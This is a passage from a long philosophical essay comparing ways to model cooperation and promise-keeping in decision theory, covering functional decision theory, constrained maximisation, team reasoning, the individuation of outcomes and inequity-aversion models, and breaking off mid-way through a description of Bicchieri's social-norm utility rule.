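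The LessWrong critic was therefore right that these repairs don't generalise. A rule of returning good for good and harm for harm might cover both Twinky and Donald, but it still wouldn't give anyone a reason to leave the second box behind.

Such terms need not be ad hoc. People do seem to have several sentiments of this kind, and a modeller who fixes their sizes in advance has to accept predictions she may not want. If she gives everyone w = 1/2 to explain why twins stay silent, she also has to predict that sympathetic people are easier to blackmail. Sympathy is ad hoc when a modeller uses it for Twinky and ignores it for Donald without giving a reason.

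### What FDT needs before it can answer

The modeller also has to give an FDT agent an account of what would follow if her decision procedure gave a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares represent this with a graph whose arrows show which facts depend on which others. To evaluate an act under CDT, the agent sets the act to a given value and follows the arrows to see what changes. Under FDT, she sets the output of her decision procedure instead and follows the arrows from there, which is a mechanical calculation once the graph exists.

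Yudkowsky and Soares's treatment of the *smoking lesion* problem shows how much depends on the graph. In this imaginary case, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. Smoking is worth 1,000 to the agent and avoiding the cancer is worth 1,000,000. They point out that the probabilities can be the same as in Newcomb's problem, with smoking in place of taking both boxes and cancer in place of the empty box. A follower of CDT can use one graph for both problems and takes the extra 1,000 each time.

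A follower of FDT needs a different graph for each problem. An arrow runs from her decision procedure to the prediction in Newcomb's problem, but none runs from it to the cancer in the lesion problem, so she leaves the 1,000 in the first case and takes it in the second. The justification is that a predictor reasons about the agent and a lesion does not. This is sensible, but the modeller has to make that judgement before applying the rule, and it determines the answer just as the size of h did.

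Yudkowsky and Soares treat the graph as an input and say that working it out from observation is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. They consider the problem technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though that assumption may well be contradictory.

Schwarz thinks the difficulty is more serious. If FDT in fact tells the agent to take one box, supposing that it tells her to take both is like supposing that 6288 and 1048 do not add up to 7336. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false statement. So if we suppose that FDT recommends two boxes, it follows that box B is empty, but also that it contains a million and that it contains a round square.

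He adds that anyone who supposes this while remaining certain of basic arithmetic no longer has coherent probabilities, because arithmetic entails that the supposition is false. The theory must also specify which of FDT's other outputs stay the same. If supposing a different answer to one problem also changes FDT's answers to others, the agent might have to choose an act because of benefits that come from a different act in another problem.

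MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, asks what FDT recommends when the predictor uses cruder methods. In one example, the predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, so she can do better than chance without running anything like the agent's decision procedure. Unless FDT includes an account of when a prediction depends on that procedure, no one can say what it recommends, so MacAskill calls it a "promissory note".

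In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) imagines two predictors who always agree about what each person will do. One checks for a gene and the other runs a simulation. FDT apparently tells the agent to take both boxes when the first predictor fills them and only one when the second does, though the boxes would have the same contents either way.

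One attempt to fill the gap, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, appeared in July 2026. It avoids impossible suppositions and gives the agent four steps. She first works out what CDT recommends, then looks for evidence that something else, such as a simulation, gives the same outputs as her decision process. Next she calculates what she could gain by acting on that match, allowing for the chance that it isn't real. Finally, she acts on it only if she expects to do better than with CDT's choice.

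In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent expects box B to be empty if she follows CDT, which would leave her with 1,000. If the predictor has simulated her with probability m, taking one box is worth at least 1,000,000m, so one-boxing is better whenever m is above one in a thousand. If the predictor only checks for a gene, she has no evidence that her decision process and the gene match in the required way, so she takes both boxes.

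This version replaces an unsolved problem in logic with an empirical question. She could, for instance, test the predictor's record in randomised trials. But agents who differ in their ability to find such matches will decide differently in the same situation, and the post accepts this. FDT therefore leaves the modeller a choice, though a narrower one than the choice of h. She can set h to any number, but she has to justify an arrow in the graph by what the predictor does, and apply the same standard to every other predictor.

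### Where a general rule leads

A decision rule that applies everywhere also determines what to do in cases its designers didn't have in mind. In the comments on Schwarz's essay, he and a reader developed an example in which Alice pays Fred 20 on Monday for walking her dog, then asks for 9 back on Friday. She convinces him that before paying, she figured out that FDT would require him to return the 9, and that this amused her so much that she paid him 20 instead of 10. By FDT's calculation, Fred ends up with 11 if he returns the money and 10 if he doesn't, so if he follows FDT, he returns it. He never promised to return anything, so a penalty for breaking promises gives him no reason to do so.

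MacAskill's *Bomb* case has higher stakes. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it, and Right is empty but costs 100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation chose Right. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. The predictor left a note saying that the prediction was Right, so the bomb is in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, and no one will ever predict her choices again.

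Under FDT, she should take Left. If her procedure chose Left, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and kept the box empty, saving her $100. Judged in advance, a policy of taking Left has a lower expected loss than one of taking Right, unless burning to death is as bad as losing more than $10²⁶. MacAskill objects that someone who knows for certain what each option will bring should take the better one, and that any plausible decision theory has to respect this. Defenders of FDT reply that he is judging the policy by its one unlucky result.

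An agent with an honour cost h of 1,500 would give up at most that much to avoid breaking her word. She keeps a promise that costs her 1,000 and breaks one that would kill her, which most people would find reasonable. The limit on h made the repair look arbitrary in the hitchhiker's case, but it also means she doesn't have to sacrifice everything to keep a promise. FDT has a limit too, but it depends on the predictor's error rate and the stakes, and with a reliable enough predictor it can be as high as we like.

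### Constrained maximisation

Philosophers had proposed similar changes to the rule long before FDT. Schwarz's referee report noted that FDT closely resembles the theory in David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Gauthier distinguishes straightforward maximisers, who always choose the act that is best for them given what others do, from *constrained maximisers*. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, provided that she does better this way than if everyone defected. Otherwise she defects. She still prefers 5 to 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but she doesn't defect to get the 5 when she expects the other player to cooperate.

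Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", so that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. Take the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When one meets a straightforward maximiser, she mistakes him for one of her own kind and he exploits her with probability q. In all other meetings, both players defect and get 1. The average payoffs are:

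- constrained maximiser = 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q
- straightforward maximiser = 1 + 4rq

The constrained maximiser does better if p/q is greater than (1 + 3r)/2r, where p is how often constrained maximisers recognise each other, q is how often they fall for an impostor, and r is the share of the population that is constrained. The ratio p/q must be above 2.5 if half the population is constrained, and above 6.5 if only a tenth is.

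The main objection is that a disposition can be worth having even though acting on it is irrational, which defenders of CDT also say about one-boxing. Parfit described a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that a robber's threats have no effect on him. It is rational for him to take the drug, even though he then acts irrationally. By the same reasoning, the constrained maximiser has good reason to become someone who turns down the 5, but she still makes a mistake each time she turns it down.

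MacAskill develops this distinction into a view he calls global CDT, which evaluates acts, dispositions and kinds of person separately, each by its own effects. On this view, defecting can be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, and he says the same about blackmail and the hitchhiker. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the separation, arguing that if it is rational to precommit to something, it is also rational to act as though one had. They add that followers of CDT should, by its own standard, stop using it in future dilemmas whenever they can, which would be strange if CDT were the correct theory of rational choice. Some causal decision theorists accept that consequence. Neither side has an argument that the other must accept, because they disagree about whether "rational" applies first to the act or to the procedure that produces it.

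Gauthier changed his test in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), where he asked whether an agent who carries out her plan does better than if she had never given the assurance or made the threat. The hitchhiker who pays is alive and 1,000 poorer, which is much better than making no promise and dying, so she should pay. Suppose Donald resolves to refuse all blackmail and Stormy makes her demand anyway. Sticking to his resolution loses him 100, but without it he would have paid only 10, so he should give in. By the same test, the agent in *Bomb* should take Right. Gauthier's revised rule distinguishes the hitchhiker from the blackmail victim on principle, without a separate sentiment for each, but it gives up the unconditional refusal that deters blackmailers.

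In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou surveys arguments that a rational agent can be resolute, sticking to a plan that conflicts with her current preferences. Some rest on the claim that it can be rational not to reconsider a plan. Others, including Gauthier's 1986 argument, start from the benefits of a way of deliberating and conclude that it is rational to act on it, even when that means choosing against one's preferences.

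*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, which proposed a generalized precommitment, tries to get FDT's recommendations without changing the agent's preferences or the theory of rational choice. In its version of *Bomb*, a man reaches for the safe box but can't take it, because he would hate himself for betraying his past self. If that feeling is what stops him, a modeller can represent it as a penalty for dishonour that outweighs his fear of burning to death, which means his preferences have changed. If something else stops him, the essay needs to explain how anyone can reasonably choose against what he prefers.

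### Sen on commitment

The economist Amartya Sen gave such an account in *Rational Fools* (1977). He distinguished *sympathy*, where someone else's situation affects your own welfare, from *commitment*, where you choose an option that you expect to leave you worse off than another available one. If hearing about torture makes you feel sick, your concern is sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, your concern is commitment.

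If the honour cost is guilt, it works like sympathy, because the hitchhiker pays to avoid feeling bad about breaking her word. A committed hitchhiker pays even though she expects to feel no worse if she keeps the money. We could tell the two apart by offering them a pill that only removes guilt. The guilt-averse hitchhiker has a reason to take it and keep the 1,000, while the committed one pays with or without it. Representing both with h = 1,500 would hide this difference.

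Whether commitment belongs in the preferences or in the decision rule depends on what the payoffs stand for. If they measure welfare, the committed hitchhiker chooses the lower payoff, so her decision rule is not maximising. If they are preferences in Hausman's sense, which include everything she considers relevant, her principle has already affected the ranking and she does what she prefers. Sen's "Rational Fools" criticises economists' use of a single ranking to represent a person's interests, welfare and choices, and its title refers to someone for whom these never differ.

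In an earlier essay, *Choice, Orderings and Morality* (1974), Sen applied a related idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players act as if they had more cooperative preferences, both do better by the preferences they actually have. Like Schwarz's engineering proposal, this uses one ranking to guide the choice and another to judge the result, but Sen's players keep their original preferences, whereas Schwarz's engineer replaces them. In either case, the modeller has to say which ranking guides the choice and when, because otherwise acting "as if" could explain too many different choices.

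### When interests already coincide

Each payoff term so far gives a player something new to care about, such as the other player's welfare or her own reputation. But some coordination problems remain even when everyone already wants the same thing.

A 2022 discussion of Schwarz's essay included a case in which three pilots decide by majority vote whether to fly on or divert to the nearest airport. They have the same data and reason in the same way, apart from a tiny chance that something has impaired one of them. A pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, and their disagreement would be evidence that one of them is impaired, which would make diverting safer. Under CDT, it therefore seems that each pilot should vote to divert, so a healthy crew would divert every time. Schwarz found this perplexing and remarked that it seemed to be a Newcomb-type problem that would be relatively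 easy to set up. That weakens his earlier claim that such problems practically never arise. Sympathy for each other would not help the pilots, since they all already want the flight to go well.

In the simpler game of *Hi-Lo*, two players choose High or Low without communicating. They get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ.

| | Other chooses High | Other chooses Low |
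|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Choosing High is obviously right, but this doesn't follow from the usual theory, because both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria. A player should choose High if she thinks the other will do so with a probability above 1/3, but his choice depends on what he expects from her. Each can conclude only that it is best to match the other's choice.

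Concern for the other player doesn't help. If each player adds w times the other's payoff to her own, the 2 becomes 2(1 + w) and the 1 becomes 1 + w. Every payoff grows in the same proportion, so for any w the threshold stays at 1/3 and both equilibria remain. The players have made no promises and face no threats. A modeller could add a bonus for choosing High, but that would be ad hoc, since its only purpose would be to produce the desired answer.

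She could instead assume that the other player is equally likely to choose High or Low. She then expects 1 from High and 0.5 from Low, so she chooses High. But this assumption treats the other player as if he chose at random, although she knows that he can reason as well as she can. Under FDT, she would choose High if the other player were a copy of her, because she would compare both choosing High with both choosing Low. FDT doesn't settle the choice when the other player is a stranger whose choice has no link to hers.

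In *team reasoning*, which the economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed, a player asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what the other will do?" She finds the combination of choices that is best for the group and does her part in it. In Hi-Lo, the best combination is for both to choose High. The payoffs stay the same, and the players no longer need to predict each other before choosing.

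In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the pair gets 6 in total if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both do. Two players who reason as a team and want the largest total therefore cooperate. But if only one reasons this way and the other defects, she gets 0. A team reasoner who cared only about the total would cooperate even with a known defector, because the pair would then get 5 instead of 2. In Sugden's version, she therefore has to do her part only when she has some assurance that the others will do theirs.

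Team reasoning does no better than sympathy across the earlier problems. It works for the twins, who together serve 2 years if both stay silent and 10 otherwise. But once the hitchhiker is in the city, paying the driver only moves money within the pair, so she has a reason to pay only if she thinks of the ride and the fare as one joint plan. Donald and Stormy, as a team, would want him to pay because exposure hurts them both. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has no stated interest that a team could share.

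The theory also leaves open when people think of themselves as a team. Bacharach held that this depends on how they see their situation, and that some situations encourage people to identify with a group. If a modeller decides after seeing the results that the cooperators reasoned as a team and the defectors did not, she is as free to fit the results as someone who chooses h after seeing who paid the driver. She can avoid this by specifying the conditions for team reasoning in advance and testing them first in Hi-Lo, where a rise in sympathy by itself should not change anyone's choice.

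## Limit what may count as part of an outcome

A modeller can fit results after the event largely because she chooses the *outcome description*, the list of features that determine whether two results count as the same for the agent. When she lowers the hitchhiker's payoff for breaking a promise, she splits the outcome of keeping 1,000 into keeping it with a clear conscience and keeping it by breaking a promise, so that the hitchhiker can value the two differently. A short proof shows that a modeller who may split outcomes wherever she likes can make any behaviour maximise utility.

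### Any pattern of choice maximises something

Suppose an observer has a complete record of what an agent did in every situation she faced. Let the outcome description include the act and the situation, with its date and the available options. The observer then defines a utility function u:

- u(act, situation) = 1 if the agent chose that act in that situation
- u(act, situation) = 0 for every other act open to her there

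The act she chose in each situation has utility 1 and the alternatives have 0, so she always chose the act with the highest utility. The proof doesn't depend on what she chose, so it works equally well for a saint, a cheat and someone who decides by rolling dice.

Adding uncertainty makes no difference. If an act could have several results, the observer assigns a utility of 1 to every possible result of the chosen act and 0 to every possible result of the others. The chosen act then has an expected utility of 1 whatever the agent believes about the probabilities, so she maximises expected utility by choosing it.

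An agent who chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A violates *transitivity*, the requirement that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If A, B and C are the only outcomes, no utility function fits her choices, because A would need a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) points out that an observer can remove the cycle by splitting only A into two outcomes. For example, the observer could assign 3 to "A when the alternative is B", 2 to B, 1 to C and 0 to "A when the alternative is C". The agent then always chooses the outcome with the higher number.

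Or suppose a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates with known cooperators every day except Tuesday. If outcomes are sums of money, her choices on Wednesday imply that 3 dollars has more utility than 5, and her choices on Tuesday imply the opposite. If the day is also part of the outcome, her choices are consistent. The observer can even describe her as having an honour cost of 2.50 that doesn't apply on Tuesdays.

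The utility function made of ones and zeros doesn't help an observer predict the agent's next choice, because it implies only that whatever she does will have utility 1.

### What a single honour cost excludes

The same construction fits someone who cares only about money. The claim that she always takes the larger sum still has content, because she could refute it by taking the smaller one. Likewise, an added term has content if some choices would contradict it.

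Suppose the hitchhiker takes ten rides with ten different fares, five of them on Tuesdays, and promises to pay each time. She can pay or not pay on each occasion, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns. If she has the same honour cost h on every ride, she pays every fare below h and none above it. Leaving aside ties, this allows only 11 patterns, in which she pays some number of the cheapest fares, from none to all ten.

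| What the modeller adds | Patterns she allows |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| One honour cost | 11 |
| One honour cost for Tuesdays and one for other days | 36 |
| A separate honour cost for each ride | 1,024 |

A single honour cost therefore excludes 1,013 patterns, including any in which the hitchhiker pays a fare of 2,000 but breaks her word to save 500, whereas a separate cost for each ride excludes none. The Tuesday model excludes 988, but it is flawed because nobody has given a reason why a promise should matter less on Tuesdays.

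If the act may count as part of the outcome, then in any of the earlier problems some utility function will make a follower of CDT choose whatever act a theorist wants. Finding such a function is therefore no evidence for CDT. Anyone who wants to predict or recommend cooperation has to say which outcomes the agent may treat as different.

### Polite choices and the menu

One simple limit would be to exclude the *menu*, the set of options the agent had, from the outcome. This would rule out "A when the alternative is B", but it would also rule out distinctions that matter in Amartya Sen's cases of polite choice. A guest finds one apple in the fruit basket and takes nothing, because she does not want to take the last one. She would have taken an apple if there had been two. If the outcome includes only the fruit she gets, she prefers nothing to an apple in the first case and an apple to nothing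 in the second. Sen argued that nobody can judge whether such choices are consistent without considering the chooser's aims or values.

Mamou retells another of Sen's examples in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (2018). A friend offers you two desserts and keeps the one you leave. You take a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But between the two apples you politely take the small one, so your choices form a cycle.

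A modeller can describe this with four numbers. Suppose the big apple is worth 3, the orange 2 and the small apple 1, and leaving your friend the smaller of two apples lowers your payoff by r. You take the small apple if 3 − r is less than 1, so r must be above 2. Although r depends on the menu, it also has implications for other situations. For instance, if nobody was going to eat the other apple, you should take the big one.

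Whether someone acted honourably also depends on the menu of options they had. Suppose a thief takes one hitchhiker's money on the way to the city, while another hitchhiker arrives with hers and refuses to pay. The driver gets nothing from either, but only the second could have paid. A description of the outcome that left out the options would be the same for both. Excluding the menu would therefore remove the empty construction, but it would also remove ordinary ideas of courtesy and good faith.

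### Broome's restriction

The philosopher John Broome illustrated the problem with a character called Maurice. As Filipović recounts the case, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains would be cowardly. Splitting "home" into two outcomes, staying at home as a coward and staying at home without being one, removes the cycle, and most readers will find Maurice's reasons sensible.

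Filipović contrasts him with Herb, an investor who wants only the highest return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative. Treating "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" as different outcomes also removes his cycle, although his reason has nothing to do with returns.

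Broome's *principle of individuation* separates them by treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He also gives a version that lets the modeller distinguish outcomes freely but requires the agent to be indifferent between any two without such a difference. The two versions have the same effect in practice. Maurice's split is legitimate if staying at home really would be cowardly, since the cowardice makes the outcome worse. Herb's is not, because Fiat shares earn the same return whatever the alternative was.

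By this standard, the hitchhiker's honour is a good candidate for inclusion, because breaking a promise to someone who saved your life is a reason to think less of the outcome. A distaste for picking up the second box in Newcomb's problem probably fails, since nobody has explained why 1,000 is worse when it comes from that box. Donald's pride is harder to judge, because people disagree about whether giving in to a blackmailer is shameful or merely unlucky. The principle may let a modeller distinguish a broken promise from a kept one, but it doesn't determine whether the difference is worth 50 or 50,000.

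### Neutrality about ends

Broome's restriction conflicts with a common view of what decision theory is for. David Hume held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome distinguishes extreme Humeans, who think reason does not constrain preferences at all, from moderate ones, who think some patterns of preference are irrational even though no single preference is. Many decision theorists are moderates in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that value in the theory means value according to the agent. On that reading, a theorist should not tell Herb what to care about.

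Broome replies that the moderate position is unstable. If agents may distinguish outcomes however they like, transitivity excludes no pattern of choice. For it to exclude any, a Humean has to say that some outcomes an agent distinguishes are really the same, or that a rational agent must be indifferent between them. Both amount to saying that some individual preferences are irrational, which she denies. So she must give up either that denial or her claim that consistency limits what people may choose.

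That is a serious difficulty for the Humean, but it does not show that Broome can supply the standard he needs. Filipović imagines Maurice spending his day at home watching a documentary about mountains and feeling silly because he has refused to climb one. If feeling silly is a good enough reason to split the outcome, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred is not, since both are unpleasant feelings about a rejected alternative. If feeling silly is not a good enough reason, Broome seems to need a list of the feelings that rationality permits. Filipović also asks why Maurice should want to be rational if that means ignoring something that matters to him.

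Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Decision Theory and Rationality* reports another objection, José Luis Bermúdez's argument that a theory based on which outcomes really are better cannot guide action, because people cannot use that ranking when deciding what to do. A hitchhiker deciding whether to pay has to rely on her own view, correct or not, of what a promise is worth.

To defend the moderate Humean, Mamou argues that decision theory starts with a description that someone claims is complete, meaning that it includes everything the agent cares about, and only then tests her preferences for consistency. This fits Hausman's view of payoffs. Maurice may say that the complete description has three outcomes or that it has four, but not both. Judging whether he has picked the right one requires a separate theory of representation, which Mamou thinks philosophers still have to develop.

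He illustrates the division with an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most respondents prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. When the same options are described by the number who will die, most prefer a one-third chance that nobody dies to the certainty that 400 do. Calling these preferences inconsistent assumes that people care only about how many live and die. If people treated being saved and not dying as different outcomes, their preferences would be consistent. Few people would accept that excuse, but transitivity and the other consistency rules do not rule it out.

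Filipović objects that Mamou has only moved the difficulty, since Herb would insist that the pairing of Fiat with Volkswagen belongs in any complete description of what he cares about. If Herb's word settles what counts under the separate theory, the theory excludes very little. Otherwise, it requires the kind of judgement that Humeans wanted to avoid.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the model. Someone predicting who will pay the driver can replace Broome's question with the empirical question of whether people treat a broken promise as a loss, and needn't decide whether they are right to. But a theorist who says that rational agents keep their word is giving advice. She has to explain why honour belongs in the description of an outcome and Herb's hatred of Fiat does not, which she can't do just by recording what people care about.

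### Dreier's rival account

James Dreier tried to defend the moderate Humean with a test that uses only the agent's own preferences. Maurice prefers staying at home without cowardice to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, so transitivity requires him to prefer staying at home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because rejecting mountaineering would make staying at home cowardly, but he can imagine it. Dreier calls a preference between such options a *non-practical preference*. If Maurice would still rather go mountaineering, his preferences are intransitive even after staying at home is split into two outcomes.

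Dreier also cares why Maurice distinguishes the outcomes. In a passage that Mamou quotes, Dreier says that Maurice is irrational if he had not noticed that his preferences formed a cycle, or had noticed and did not care. So two people can make the same choices even though only one of them is rational.

The test works better for honour than for cowardice, because the hitchhiker can face the relevant choice in real life. The driver could release her from her promise when they reach the city. If only the promise had stopped her from keeping the money, we should expect her to keep it now. If she pays anyway, the modeller was wrong to attribute her earlier payment to h alone, and should consider gratitude or a concern for fairness.

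Filipović notes, however, that Herb can also have every non-practical preference that Dreier requires, because he may well prefer "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" to Volkswagen. His practical choices are still cyclic, and adding imaginary choices does not make the practical ones look any more reasonable.

Mamou adds that asking about the wrong pair can mislead. His Mauricette makes the same cyclic choices as Maurice, but she does so because going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She loves skiing and would always choose the mountains over home, so she fails the test that Maurice passed, although her choices make as much sense as his. Alanis is like Mauricette except that she would prefer "home when the alternative is Rome" to mountaineering. That preference lets her pass the test, although it has nothing to do with her cycle.

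Dreier could reply by testing every pair of outcomes, as Mamou recognises, but testing them all quickly becomes unmanageable. If an option counts as a different outcome for each alternative it is paired with, three destinations make 6 outcomes and 15 pairs, and Maurice could face only 3 of those pairs as choices. Ten destinations make 4,005 pairs, and he could face 45. For the rest, a modeller would have to rely on what he says he would prefer in situations that cannot occur.

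### Restrictions that do not judge the agent's reasons

Filipović's own solution is to keep descriptions of outcomes coarse and give up transitivity as a universal requirement. Outcomes would be things that a person can choose, exchange and end up with, regardless of what the alternatives were. Their history may still count, so he follows an example of Dreier's and treats a stolen 100 dollars as different from a gift of 100 dollars. Cowardice in turning down the mountain would not count, so Maurice's preferences would form a cycle, but he could still be rational. Honour is a borderline case, because the promise is part of the money's history but the breach depends on an option to pay that the hitchhiker turned down.

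The usual argument for transitivity also uses coarse descriptions. In a *money pump*, a trader exploits someone whose preferences form a cycle. Herb owns Fiat shares and pays a small fee to exchange them for Volkswagen, another to exchange those for Renault, and a third to get Fiat back. He ends up with the shares he started with and has paid three fees. But the trader could do the same to Sen's polite guest, by charging her to swap her small apple for an orange, the orange for a big apple, and the big apple for the small one once she is embarrassed to be holding the larger one. So being open to exploitation doesn't distinguish Herb's whim from the guest's good manners. Such exploitation may also be rare in practice. Filipović cites a review by Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig of more than 100 studies, which found no evidence that people who violated the consistency rules had lost money in this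 way.

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) states a stricter limit as an axiom called Realized Outcome Sufficiency. Under this axiom, two decisions are equally good if they give the same probabilities of the same observed outcomes, regardless of what the decisions were or what else was true of the situation. This axiom and four others all hold exactly when utility depends on the realised outcome alone.

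If the observed outcome is a sum of money, the axiom rules out the construction with ones and zeros, because two acts that yield the same sum must get the same number. It also rules out counting honour, because a hitchhiker who keeps 1,000 by breaking her word has the same sum as one who keeps 1,000 without having promised anything. The modeller could count honour by including the broken promise in the observed outcome, but she would then have to decide again what an outcome may include.

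A more moderate restriction is that a feature must be identifiable without knowing what the agent chose. Breaking a promise qualifies, because anyone who heard the hitchhiker's promise can tell before she acts that keeping the money would break it. The restriction excludes the feature that the ones and zeros depended on, which was being the option she chose. It also excludes splitting A into "A ranked higher" and "A ranked lower", a device that Filipović describes. Guilt qualifies only if the modeller has some evidence of it besides the payment it is meant to explain.

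The day being Tuesday can also count as part of an outcome, as can Volkswagen being on Herb's list. So could a table of dates that a modeller drew up after seeing when someone kept her promises. Each date can be identified without knowing that person's choices, but the modeller used those choices to decide which dates to include. The modeller therefore has to choose the features before seeing the choices and give each feature the same weight wherever it occurs, which means writing a general rule for turning situations into payoffs. Even then, a rule about Tuesdays would be allowed until tests on new choices refuted it.

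### Explaining cooperation by ruling things out

People who add honour to a model often want to explain why cooperation occurred, and a term that fits every case cannot do that. Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, use two conditions from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. A theory that explains by unifying different phenomena needs *range*, meaning it covers many of them, and *stringency*, meaning it also rules things out. Northcott and Alexandrova argue that utility maximisation has plenty of range but lacks stringency, because economists define utility so thinly that almost any behaviour could maximise it.

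Northcott and Alexandrova's main case is the informal truces between enemy soldiers in the trenches of the First World War. The political scientist Robert Axelrod explained these truces as cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side held its fire as long as the other did. Many details fit this account, such as the limited retaliation that followed a breach. Northcott and Alexandrova answer that fitting the details is not enough to explain them, since the law of gravity is consistent with the same details and does not explain them.

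Some details did not fit Axelrod's explanation. Retaliation was typically three times as strong as the original breach, whereas the strategy he favoured called for equal retaliation. The soldiers also came to feel a moral obligation to keep the truces, which made them last longer. Axelrod acknowledged that the easiest way to represent this was to change the players' payoffs. Northcott and Alexandrova note that this may make it a different game, in which case the truces' survival would no longer support the original explanation.

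The changed payoffs could still be part of a good explanation, since the soldiers' sense of obligation was real and their letters give evidence of it. But the historian Tony Ashworth estimated that truces existed only about a quarter of the time. A modeller who gives soldiers a high h wherever a truce held and a low h elsewhere will match the record perfectly, without explaining why only some parts of the front were quiet.

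Ashworth found that truces occurred overwhelmingly between non-elite units, whose attitudes and incentives differed from those of elite troops. A modeller could therefore make h depend on unit type, which she can look up without knowing where the truces were. Her model would then rule out lasting truces between elite units facing the same conditions as non-elite ones, and finding a few well-documented ones would count against it.

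## Write one rule that turns situations into payoffs

A modeller who makes a soldier's loss of honour depend on his unit has begun to write a general rule. A complete rule takes three inputs: the material game (the players' options and the material payoff of each result), its history (who promised what and who has already cheated), and the social context (who the players are and what the people around them expect). It returns each player's utility for every possible outcome. A few numbers in the rule may differ between people, such as how much someone minds cheating, but each person's numbers must stay the same across problems. A modeller who infers Donald's pride from how he treats one blackmailer must use the same number for the next blackmailer, and must apply the same rule to Twinky and her clone.

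The game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, read as dollars, is a convenient place to compare such rules.

### Disliking unequal results

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, began with a puzzle. People exploit their bargaining power in competitive markets but often share when they bargain in pairs, and they cooperate in some experiments and defect in others. The two economists proposed that some people dislike unequal results, whether they are behind or ahead. For two players:

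- utility = own money − α × (amount by which she is behind) − β × (amount by which she is ahead)

They assume that β is at least 0 and less than 1. They also assume that it is no greater than α, since people mind being behind more than being ahead. At β = 0.5, a player who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At β = 1, she would throw a dollar away to reduce her lead, which they find implausible. They set no upper limit on α.

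When both players make the same choice, their payoffs are equal, so each has a utility of 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. A player who cheats a cooperator is 5 ahead, so her utility is 5 − 5β. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if β is at least 0.4 for both players, since 5 − 5β is then no more than 3. The player she cheats is 5 behind and has a utility of −5α, which is always less than 1, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium too.

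If β is above 0.4, she cooperates when the probability that the other player will cooperate is at least (1 + 5α)/(5α + 5β − 1). This threshold is 0.875 for α = β = 0.5 and always above 2/3 within Fehr and Schmidt's limits, so within those limits inequity aversion can't explain why a player would cooperate when she thinks her partner will probably defect. The conditional honour cost discussed earlier can explain this, because a player with h = 11 cooperates even if she thinks her partner has only slightly more than a one in ten chance of cooperating.

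The same α has to predict behavior in other games. In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers a responder a share of some money, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. Accepting a share s below one half gives the responder a utility of s − α(1 − 2s), so the responder refuses any share below α/(1 + 2α). Someone with α = 0.5 refuses offers below a quarter. An experimenter could therefore estimate α from the ultimatum game and use it to predict play in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Fehr and Schmidt later explained that they wanted a simple theory with quantitative, testable predictions, though economists have argued over it ever since.

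The hitchhiker is harder to fit in. Suppose she and the driver start out equal. If we count only the fare, paying puts her 2,000 behind him, so inequity aversion gives her another reason to keep the money. If we also count her rescue as a gain of 1,000,000, she is far ahead of him, and paying narrows the gap by 2,000 at a cost of 1,000. She then pays if β is at least 0.5. Whether she promised anything doesn't matter in either case.

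### Paying for the harm a breach causes

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri makes the cost depend on a social norm. A norm works like a function that takes what others do and returns what a player ought to do. It need not cover every case, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma it might require a player to cooperate with a cooperator but not specify how to treat a defector.

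When someone breaks the norm, the rule finds the player, other than the violator, who loses most compared with what the norm would have given them. It multiplies that loss by k, a number that measures how sensitive a person is to the norm:

- utility = own money − k × (largest loss that the breach causes another player)

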